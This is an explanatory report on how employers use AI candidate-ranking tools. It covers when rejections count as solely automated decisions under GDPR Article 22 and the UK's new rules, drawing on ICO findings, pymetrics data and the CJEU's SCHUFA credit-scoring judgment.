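# Direct and human-reviewed use of AI outputs in hiring and similar decisions

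## How AI ranking tools enter a hiring decision

A candidate ranking tool is software that scores or orders applicants by their predicted suitability for a job. An employer can advance applicants on the score alone, or give the score to a recruiter who considers it alongside the rest of the application before deciding. The difference matters in law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal data, restricts important decisions about people in which no human plays a real part. Banks that score borrowers, platforms that deactivate drivers and employment services that sort job-seekers into groups face the same legal question, and much of the case law comes from them.

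The employer chooses the tool and is responsible for what happens to applicants. Under the GDPR, it is usually the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. The vendor builds the tool and often runs it. The candidate supplies the data and may never learn about the tool. The regulator enforces data protection law; in the United Kingdom, this is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

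Employers mostly buy these tools because they receive so many applications. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. In the CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026*, a report from the British professional body for HR staff, more employers reported a rise in applications from unsuitable candidates over the past year (58%) than from suitable ones (33%).

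### One application, step by step

Vendors rarely let outsiders see how applications move through their systems. One exception is pymetrics, an American company that assessed applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

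An applicant to one of these positions went from the employer's site to the pymetrics platform and played 12 or 16 games. The games were meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. Software turned the play into features, the measurements that a statistical model takes as input. The company kept these features for 330 days, so someone who applied for another pymetrics-assessed job within that time did not play again.

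A model then converted the features into a score between 0 and 1. For each client, pymetrics trained the model on at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and on random profiles from the pymetrics database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played more like the people who already held the job than like the general pool. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether people who play that way also do the job well.

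The next step was to apply a cut-off, the score or rank below which candidates do not go forward. The standard pymetrics cut-off was 0.5. Applicants above it were labelled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cut-off. The employer then invited people to interview or turned them down. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That inference is reasonable, but their data contain the recommendations, not the letters that employers sent afterwards.

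Employers also use software that scores skills from CVs and written applications, or predicts how likely a candidate is to succeed in the rest of the selection process, according to the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Some tools score interview transcripts. Where the tool uses a large language model, the vendor can give it the job description and the CV as plain text and instruct it to grade the match, so nobody has to define features by hand. The model returns a grade, perhaps with a few lines of justification. These can read like a recruiter's note, which makes it easy to forget that no recruiter has opened the file. A language model can also grade the same CV differently on two runs, which matters to anyone who later has to audit the process. The pymetrics models were deterministic, so the same play always produced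 the same score.

After the candidates have been graded, the steps are the same for every kind of tool: ranking the candidates, applying a cut-off and acting on the result. An applicant's outcome depends only on her own data if the employer rejects everyone below 0.5, but it also depends on who else applied that week if the employer keeps the top 200.

### Output, recommendation and decision

Suppose an applicant scores 0.43. That score is an output, a prediction about her, and it has not affected her yet. "Do not recommend" is a recommendation, which combines the output with a rule for using it. A person at the vendor or the employer chose that rule. The decision is the rejection itself, which removes her from consideration.

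People in the trade often confuse direct use of AI outputs with human-reviewed use. A vendor who assures a client that the tool "only makes recommendations" may be describing the software accurately, but that doesn't tell us what the employer does with the recommendations. If the employer's system automatically sends a rejection email to every applicant with an unfavorable label, the tool's recommendation is the hiring decision.

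The ICO uses an insurer to draw the line in its draft guidance, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026). The insurer's system analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe" and converts the class into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Setting the premium on the basis of that score, with no meaningful human involvement, is automated decision-making. A hiring score works the same way. Every ranking tool profiles candidates, but whether an automated decision follows depends on what the employer does with the profile. (The line is less clean than the example suggests, because the EU's highest court has held that a credit score can itself count as a decision when a lender relies on it heavily enough.)

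### Direct and mediated use

Use of an AI output is direct if the output takes effect on a person before anyone considers their case, and mediated if someone considers the output along with other material and then decides.

The terms "direct use" and "mediated use" describe how an employer uses a tool's output, not the software itself. Two employers might buy the same tool, set the same cut-off and receive an application from the same woman with the same score of 0.43. The first has connected the tool to its applicant database, so a rejection email goes out automatically overnight, which is direct use. At the second, a recruiter reads her CV and covering letter alongside the score, notices six years in a closely related job and invites her to interview. This is mediated use, and it still would be if the recruiter had read everything and turned her down.

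Bommasani and colleagues report that real clients of pymetrics also used its recommendations in different ways. Some clients saw two labels, others a red, yellow and green display, and others five tiers. The researchers also cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applications, in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time, so whoever chose the shortlist was evidently not relying on the ranking alone.

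Reviewing everyone below the cut-off takes a long time when there are many applicants. At the average pymetrics rate, 4,180 of the company's 10,000 applicants would fall below it, and a recruiter who gave each of them five minutes would need about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. An employer who bought the tool to save that time has a strong reason to skip the review, so a process that the policy document describes as mediated can be direct for thousands of people. If a recruiter selects all 4,180 names and clicks "reject", the use is still direct, because the recruiter has weighed none of the rejections despite formally signing off each one. In its earlier audits of AI recruitment tools, the ICO found that developers may design a tool to support decisions but employers sometimes use it to make them.

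### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has serious effects on them. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit-scoring case mentioned above, the judges divided the provision into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly.
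2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. In practice this means that no person had a meaningful part in it, and a good deal of argument turns on how much human influence is enough.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person, or affects the person "similarly significantly". A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. Rejection for a job usually belongs under the second heading, since it leaves the applicant's rights as they were but may alter her income and career.

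Article 22 applies only if all three conditions are met, but the rest of the GDPR applies either way. Genuine mediated use does not meet the second condition. Direct use to reject candidates will normally meet all three.

Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of decisions the rule covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any ...". Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles; they guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Regulators ask whether the human involvement was meaningful, so they generally do not accept that a single click by a recruiter takes the process outside the rule, even though a literal reading of "any" would allow it.

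Although Article 22(1) uses the word "right", the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it is a prohibition in principle, which an employer can breach even if no candidate complains. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent.

The rule is older than current AI tools. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already required member states to protect people from significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work and creditworthiness. Each country implemented the directive through its own legislation. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive with a single, directly applicable text. It also mentioned profiling by name and added explicit consent to the exceptions. The rule does not depend on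 AI, so a ten-line script that rejects everyone without a certain degree can meet the three conditions as well as a neural network can.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles still cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 prohibited these decisions with some exceptions, whereas the new articles generally allow them if employers apply set safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. A company that uses the same tool to recruit in London and Paris can therefore be subject to different rules in each city.

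### How many employers use these tools

The most dramatic figures come from companies with a commercial interest. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees by the CV-writing service MyPerfectResume, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions and that 65% have AI that rejects applicants before any human review. Another CV service, Resume Genius, polled 1,000 American hiring managers for a 2026 report. According to Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% said that their companies use AI somewhere in recruiting, but only 35% use it to screen or rank applications. The 65% and 35% figures can hardly both be right, because software has to screen applicants before it can reject them. Differences in question wording probably explain most of the gap, and neither figure deserves much weight.

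Sources with less at stake give lower figures. SHRM, the American professional body for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that use AI in HR and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so 27% is best read as an upper limit on the use of AI ranking in that sample. SHRM did not weight the sample to match the wider economy. In Germany, a quarterly survey by the staffing company Randstad and the ifo economic research institute received answers from 538 HR managers (Randstad, 2025). Among firms that use AI in recruiting, 33% use it to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to make a first selection.

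Official statistics do not isolate hiring, but they suggest that most employers do not use AI to rank candidates. Eurostat figures show that 20.0% of EU businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to the European Data Portal's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The British figure for mid-2026 is 35% of businesses with ten or more employees, according to UKTN's *UK businesses ‘use AI to support staff, not replace them’* (2026). Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports that a study for the European Commission found algorithms or AI making some traditionally managerial decisions in a quarter of European workplaces, though that count includes shift scheduling and surveillance as well as recruitment. Bommasani and colleagues repeat an often-cited claim that over 90% of American employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms,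 but they take it from an earlier source, and "algorithms" is a much wider category than AI.

The share of employers that use ranking tools understates the share of candidates who encounter one, because large firms adopt these tools more often and receive the most applications. In the German survey, 47% of large firms that recruit with AI use it to analyse CVs, compared with 23% of small ones. The 156 employers in the pymetrics data together account for over three million applicants.

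There seems to be no official or academic figure for automatic rejection. The closest is an ICO inquiry that contacted 37 employers during 2025 and examined how they used their tools. It concluded that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. The ICO had picked the 37 because they appeared to use automated recruitment, so the proportion cannot be generalised to all employers. Most of the 37 had thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them.

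## Finding the point at which each candidate's outcome is settled

Most of the employers that the ICO contacted believed that their recruiters, not their software, decided who went forward. They may well have been right about the candidates whose applications a recruiter had read. But a single hiring process can treat candidates very differently, and those whose applications nobody reads are usually the ones rejected. Asking whether the whole process is automated hides this difference, so it is better to ask what settled each candidate's outcome, even if the answer differs between two applicants for the same job.

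### Mapping the stages

Start by listing every point between the application form and the job offer at which some candidates stop. Include the ones that nobody thinks of as a stage, such as the moment when the recruiter closes the list and goes home. For each point, write down:

- how many candidates reached it and how many went on;
- what separated the two groups;
- which applications a person had read before the separation took effect;
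- what happened to the candidates who stopped, including those who never heard anything.

The next step is to group the candidates by where they stopped and identify what last determined each group's outcome. The last event is often a formality. In *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?*, guidance that predates the 2026 change in British law, the ICO tells organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. A workable rule is to look for the last step at which something about the particular candidate could have changed the result. When a recruiter rejects candidates in bulk, that step is the scoring rather than the recruiter's click.

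The policy document is a poor source for mapping where outcomes are settled, because it describes what recruiters should do. The applicant database is better, if it logs who opened which file and when. If nobody opened a candidate's file before the rejection went out, that is good evidence that nobody considered its contents, though opening a file doesn't prove that someone did.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

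Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. The form asks whether the applicant has a permit to work in the country, and the system turns away the 150 people who answer "no". A ranking tool scores the other 850. A recruiter reads applications from the top of the list, stops after 60 and invites 12 people to interview. A week later she selects the remaining 838 and sends them a standard rejection.

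| Group | Candidates | What last determined the outcome | Use of the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" to the permit question | 150 | A fixed rule that the employer set | None |
| Ranked, but the recruiter never opened the application | 790 | The rank | Direct in effect |
| Recruiter read the application and did not invite them | 48 | The recruiter's judgment | Mediated |
| Interviewed | 12 | The interviewers' judgment | Mediated |

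The use is mediated for 60 people, if the recruiter had real influence over their cases, and direct in effect for 790, or 93% of those ranked. A privacy notice from the employer stating that "a recruiter makes all shortlisting decisions" would be accurate for the 60 but false for almost everyone else.

At three minutes each, a recruiter would need 42.5 hours to read all 850 applications but only three hours to read 60. The tool saves 39.5 hours because the recruiter doesn't read the other 790 applications, so the employer can't save all of that time and also claim that a person considered every applicant.

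If she instead reads a random sample of 40 of the 790, which takes another two hours, and is free to return any of them to consideration, the use becomes mediated for those 40 but stays direct for the other 750. The sample is still useful because it gives the employer some idea of how many good candidates the tool is screening out. But the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, since some decisions will never receive one.

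She could also glance at all 850 applications, which would take less than two and a half hours at ten seconds each. The ICO considered something very similar in its study of employers.

### What the ICO found

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence that employers provided between March 2025 and January 2026. To find employers, the ICO searched the web and collected client names from case studies on more than ten vendors' websites. It then read the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose a mix of sectors, vendors and recruitment stages. It held video meetings with 16 employers and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools from both the candidate's and the employer's side. Employers also supplied privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how they process data.

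Employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says this was not an audit or an investigation. It named no employers or tools, and it looked at how organisations had arranged the work, not at what happened to particular candidates. The ICO inferred from what employers told and showed it that 16 of them were "likely" to be making solely automated decisions. This inference seems sound enough, because employers had little reason to describe their human review as worse than it was.

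The employers argued that a human made the decision because hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went to the next stage. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, the employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from leaning too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The scores thus determined both whom managers read first and the outcome for candidates at the bottom, whom managers either rejected as a formality or ignored.

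One of its case studies describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the label and a copy of the candidate's answers, and was trained to review all of the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions. So if the recruiter with 850 applications glanced at each one for ten seconds, that would not stop the decisions from being solely automated.

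The ICO doesn't spell out what follows for the amber group. By the same reasoning, the manager decided the cases of the amber candidates whose answers they read, and the tool decided the rest. Two amber candidates would then be in different legal positions if the manager had time to read only one candidate's answers. An employer can hardly run a hiring process that way, so unless its records show whose answers the manager read, it would be safer to treat every amber rejection as automated.

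The ICO says human involvement must be consistent, reaching every candidate at a given stage and not just those who score well. It contrasts the traffic-light case with one in which a recruiter reviews everyone's scores, profiles and interview answers, with their CVs also available, and then decides. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to that recruiter's decisions. An employer can instead let the tool decide, but must then give candidates the legal safeguards for automated decisions. All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

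The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. The exact figure may be unreliable, as with other polls by companies that sell to recruiters, but the survey suggests that some employers know that nobody reads the rejected applications.

### Rules that people set and judgments that systems make

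In the worked example, no person looked at the 150 applicants without a work permit either. The ICO saw employers begin with yes-or-no questions of this kind, known as "kill questions", but it does not count the result as a "decision" because the question only enforces a static rule. On its reading, a decision follows from some consideration, evaluation or analysis of a person's information. Its draft guidance compares a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept with a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent. The card system carries out a decision that a human has already made, while the lettings system reaches a decision by evaluating the person's information.

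In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a set of use cases, the ICO treats a tool that emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark as making automated decisions, even though a manager chose the desired traits beforehand. On this view, "reject everyone below 0.5" isn't a static rule just because people chose the cut-off or the traits the tool rewards. People configure the tool long before any real candidate applies, so they can't alter the outcome for a particular person.

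The way to classify a filter is to look at what the system compares with the threshold, not at who wrote the threshold, since a person nearly always did. The permit rule applies to a fact that the candidate stated, while the cut-off applies to an evaluation that the software produced.

This sorts most filters, but not all. Software marks a multiple-choice aptitude test by counting correct answers against a key that someone wrote, which involves very little judgment. Yet an older ICO draft, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, treats removing the bottom half of candidates on their test scores alone as a solely automated decision. It approves of the same test when the score is one factor alongside a group exercise and an interview, both of which people mark. Presumably the test differs from a kill question about work permits because its score measures ability.

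Applying a minimum requirement may or may not involve a judgment by the software. If a candidate is rejected for ticking "no" when the form asks about a required degree, the software has applied a static rule. If it reads her CV and works out that her foreign diploma is not equivalent, it has made a judgment, which may be wrong. The older draft gives the example of a financial firm that uses AI to remove applicants who don't meet its minimum criteria. The system is 99.9% accurate, so among 20,000 applicants it is likely to remove about 20 suitable ones, and the ICO says that each of them has the right to challenge the decision. Filters on commuting distance, gaps in employment or years of experience are harder to classify, because a person wrote the rule but the software may have to interpret a CV to apply it, so the cautious course is to count them as decisions.

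None of this guidance is firmly settled. The ICO wrote the older draft before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and planned to update its recruitment guidance during 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The exemption for static rules is also a British reading. Davis and Schwemer (2023) note in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that Recital 71 of the EU text says a decision "may include a measure", and they argue for interpreting "decision" broadly. On that view, a short script that rejects everyone without a certain degree could well be making decisions under EU law, even though it only enforces a rule under the British reading.

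In either country, the map should include the 150 applicants. Someone who misread the permit question is ruled out just as surely as someone with a low score, and the employer won't find out about the mistake unless it checks.

### Cases with no visible cut-off

The recruiter in the example had no instruction to stop at 60. Perhaps she had found enough good people, or her working day had ended. In effect there was a cut-off at rank 60, although her employer could truthfully say that it has none. In an almost identical use case from the ICO, managers interview the highest-ranked candidates, and a manager then rejects the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO classes those rejections as automated.

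The recruiter judged that the first 60 applications contained 12 people worth meeting, and stopping there was sensible if the ranking is any good. But that judgment covered only those 60 applications, so the candidate at rank 61 would have had the same result whatever her covering letter said. The effective cut-off also moves with the recruiter's workload, so an application at rank 55 might be read in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

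A default sort order can have the same effect, even in a company that doesn't think it is ranking anyone. The dashboard opens with the highest "match" at the top, and the recruiter works downwards. *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, reports that algorithmic assessments were the default and that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. A candidate could therefore appear on the first page or the fifth partly by chance. The employer can check whether the order matters by looking at where the opened applications appeared in the list. If nearly all of them come from the top, the order is settling outcomes. A more direct test is to shuffle the list for one vacancy and see whether recruiters choose different people.

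If the dashboard sorts by date instead, late applicants may lose out even though no software has evaluated them. Sorting by date would hardly count as a decision under the ICO's definition. The EU position is less certain because Article 22 can in principle cover automated processing that isn't profiling, as Davis and Schwemer note.

Some employers fill a job without ever telling the other candidates, whose status still reads "under review" months after the new employee has started. For those candidates this is a rejection, even though the employer may feel that it hasn't made a decision about them. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. It doesn't discuss abandoned applications, but the definition seems wide enough to include them, and its study treated managers who did nothing about low-scoring candidates much like managers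 who rubber-stamped a rejection. On the map, the outcome belongs at the moment when the employer could no longer have chosen the candidate, usually when someone else accepted the job. If the first choice turns the job down and the recruiter then reads another 30 applications, the use becomes mediated for those 30.

AI interviews raise a different problem, because the software gathers the evidence as well as assessing it. Suppose a chatbot interviews every candidate and a recruiter reads the transcripts. If she reads all of them before deciding, and is free to disagree with any score, the use is mediated, even though no human spoke to the candidates. If she reads only the high scorers' transcripts, everyone else is in the same position as the 790. If she reads AI-written summaries instead, everything she knows about the interviews comes from the system she is supposed to check. The ICO expects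 reviewers to take account of the data behind an output, which is hard to do from a summary.

The chatbot may also affect the outcome before a recruiter has a full transcript to read. If it ends some interviews early because the first answers were weak, that is a separate stage and needs its own line on the map. The transcript a recruiter later reads will be incomplete because the software cut the interview short.

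### Binns and Veale on multi-stage profiling

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Michael Veale, of the law faculty at University College London, analysed this problem five years before the ICO published its findings. Debate about Article 22 had mostly concerned the meaning of "meaningful" human input and "significant" effects. In the abstract for a 2020 talk on the work, published by the Cambridge law centre CIPIL (2020), Binns explains that difficulties would remain even if both terms were fully defined, because Article 22 refers to "a decision" while real processes have several stages. The amount of human input can vary between stages and between the people who pass through them. Software might support a human decision, sort cases before people see them (triage), or combine several people's decisions into one result.

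Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, set out five complications. All of them arise in the example of the 1,000 applicants:

1. Human input may be adequate in general and still be absent for a subset of people. Here the subset is the 790.
2. It is unclear where the decision is located. It could be the scoring, the recruiter's choice to stop reading, or the mass rejection a week later, and a human took part in only two of these.
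3. "Significance" might depend on what a step could do to a person or only on what it did. The ranking could have ended anyone's application, but the 60 came through it unharmed.
4. Automation at an early stage can foreclose later outcomes, whatever people do afterwards. The interviewers might be superb judges of character, but they will never meet candidate 61.
5. Attention to the final step may distract from the earlier ones. An auditor who sat in on the 12 interviews would see careful human decisions and nothing else.

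In the online law review Jotwell in 2022, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called the fifth perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the final decision-maker's choices. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes one such step, a tool that the British Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office dropped the tool before the case could be heard, so no court ruled on the argument.

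Selective automation can also favour the people it affects. Under the EU's rules for its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, the system approves a traveller automatically if its checks find nothing, and an official handles every other case, so no one is refused without human review. Ranked hiring usually does the reverse, with people reviewing the candidates who progress and automation settling the outcome for the rest. Palmiotto, following Veale and Binns, thinks that Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions too because, unlike the parallel EU directive on law enforcement, it is not limited to "adverse" effects. This matters little in hiring, because the automated outcomes there are mostly harmful.

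Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases. The ICO has since addressed the first complication fairly clearly by requiring a human to be involved in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. That also deals with much of the fourth, because a careful interview no longer makes up for an unread application. On the third, the ICO tells organisations in its draft guidance to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who will be significantly affected and who won't. An employer doesn't know in advance which 60 applications its recruiter will open, so in practice it would have to prepare the safeguards for all 850.

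The EU has no equivalent answer for hiring yet, although the credit-scoring judgment helps locate the decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. National regulators will soon have to take a position. According to *Automated Recruitment*, an article published on 3 December 2026 by the compliance software company Privacy Track, the European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

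## Deciding whether a score already counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held on 7 December 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily enough. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), was the court's first judgment on Article 22. It rejected the position of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which said that it only supplied information and that the lenders that buy its scores made the decisions. Most people would say much the same about a vendor and an employer when the employer rejects an applicant because of the vendor's score.

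### The refused loan

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as the others in the group did (paragraph 14 of the judgment). After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman the Court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

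SCHUFA told OQ her score (85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its clients, and that the clients made the actual decisions about contracts (paragraph 16).

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then sued the state of Hesse in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden to challenge the rejection. SCHUFA joined the proceedings, but the lender did not join or make submissions to the CJEU, so the judges never heard its own account of how it had used her score.

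### How the Court reached its answer

The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision when the agency passes the score to another company that "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract (paragraph 27). The CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) one by one.

The Court cited Recital 71 and concluded that the concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability (paragraphs 44 to 46).

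**Solely automated processing.** The Court treated this condition as met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated (paragraph 47). The Court looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, so it makes no difference to this condition whether a bank employee later reads the file and signs the refusal letter.

To decide whether a credit score has a legal or similarly significant effect, the Court looked at how lenders use it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48). The Court concluded that the score therefore affects the applicant significantly (paragraph 49), and that calculating it counts as a decision in itself because it plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit (paragraph 50).

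The Court then considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could call its scoring preparatory and avoid Article 22. OQ would have no right to have SCHUFA explain its scoring logic, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The lender might have a duty to explain, but it generally doesn't know how the score works (paragraph 63). The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and interpreted "decision" broadly to close it (paragraphs 60 to 62).

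SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied (paragraph 64). The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring provided one.

### The objection that profiling is not deciding

Article 22(1) refers to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The natural reading is that a profile comes first and a person or system then uses it to decide. The ICO's insurer example follows this reading, since the risk score is profiling and only the premium is a decision. In the SCHUFA judgment, the same calculation is both the profiling and the decision. On that approach, almost any automated score about a person would meet the first two conditions, so whether Article 22(1) applies would depend almost entirely on whether the score has a significant effect. Genicot finds it curious that the Court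 examined whether the score determined the outcome for OQ when it discussed effects, rather than when it discussed whether there was a decision.

(The judgment does not bind British courts, because the CJEU gave it after the Brexit transition period had ended, though they may take it into account.)

This also means that a score's legal status depends on what the buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Genicot, crediting Binns and Veale, points out that this is awkward for the agency, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the score.

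In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing of the law firm Bird & Bird also question the judgment's factual basis. They write that credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors besides the score, and they conclude that the judgment rests on a "questionable premise".

This isn't a strong objection to the legal test, because a contract shows what lenders agreed to do, whereas the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what they did. But the CJEU's judgment gives no figures or bank records to support that finding. The CJEU took the finding from the Wiesbaden court, as it normally does when a national court asks it to interpret EU law. So the judgment establishes what follows if lenders draw strongly on a score, but not that every German lender does.

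The reply to the complaint about blurring is that a strict line would be easy to exploit. A bank that calculates its own scores and automatically refuses low scorers is plainly within Article 22. If buying the score from another company took the bank's customers outside the rule, or left them with a right to an explanation that nobody could give, companies could weaken the protection by dividing the work. This seems a better argument than the one from wording, and Article 22 does not require a decision to be the last step in a process. But the argument justifies the broad reading mainly where two organisations share the work.

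Genicot suggests that one way to end the uncertainty is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. This would follow the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for. But disclosure is a much lighter burden than the prohibition in Article 22. Extending that prohibition to scores that a careful lender barely considers would be hard to justify.

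### Proving that someone relied on the score

If a score counts as a decision only when the bank relies on it, a rejected person has to show that the bank did so, and she rarely knows how the bank works. German courts disagreed about how much she had to prove. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to explain its score to a claimant (LG Bayreuth, 2025). That July the Munich appeal court was stricter, holding in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025) that a person cannot obtain an injunction against scoring without setting out a decision that rested decisively on the score. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained that Germany's civil courts had mostly carried on with "business as usual" and found new arguments for their old position.

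The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed the problem on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case (I ZR 227/25). SCHUFA had given a man a table of the scores it had sent to clients over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more, and considered it irrelevant whether any score had harmed him.

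The Federal Court accepted that calculating the score is a decision even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. But it held that the score affects a person significantly only if a third party relies on it decisively when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Binns and Veale had asked whether significance depends on what a step could do to someone or only on what it did. The Dresden court had in effect chosen the first answer, and the Federal Court chose the second. SCHUFA says it calculated one of the man's scores, the "base score", only for his own information. If so, Article 22 does not cover that score.

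The Federal Court required less proof from claimants than several appeal courts had, including the one in Munich. Pfitzer explains that a claimant needs to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the decision rested decisively on the score, and the agency has to rebut that presumption. SCHUFA could not do so merely by pointing out that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness independently, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. The same reasoning weakens Boardman and Lölfing's point about contract terms.

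Dresden now has to hear four such cases again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Beata Hubrig, writing in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), considers the rulings a dangerous change of course that few people noticed. Her title means "transparency only when it hurts", which is a fair description of one consequence. Someone who wants to check how a score works before applying for a loan has no right to that explanation under Article 22 until a company has used the score against her. (The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in a 2025 case about a ten-euro phone contract, described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).)

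### Measuring reliance in hiring

The CJEU described reliance in three ways: the third party "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It did not say how these relate or where the threshold lies. CMS's *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI* notes that the Court left open how much freedom the final human decision-maker must have.

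"Almost all cases" is the only one of the three that an employer can easily count, but it works badly in hiring because most applicants are rejected. In the earlier example, the recruiter invited 12 of 850 ranked applicants to interview and rejected the other 98.6%. Even if the tool had assigned scores at random and the recruiter had ignored them, almost all applicants with low scores would have been rejected.

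Comparing high and low scorers is more informative. The recruiter invited 12 of the 60 applicants at the top of the ranking (20%) and none of the other 790. If rank had made no difference to an applicant's chances, about 11 of the 12 invitations would have gone to the 790. She drew strongly on the ranking in any ordinary sense, even if she never looked at a numerical score.

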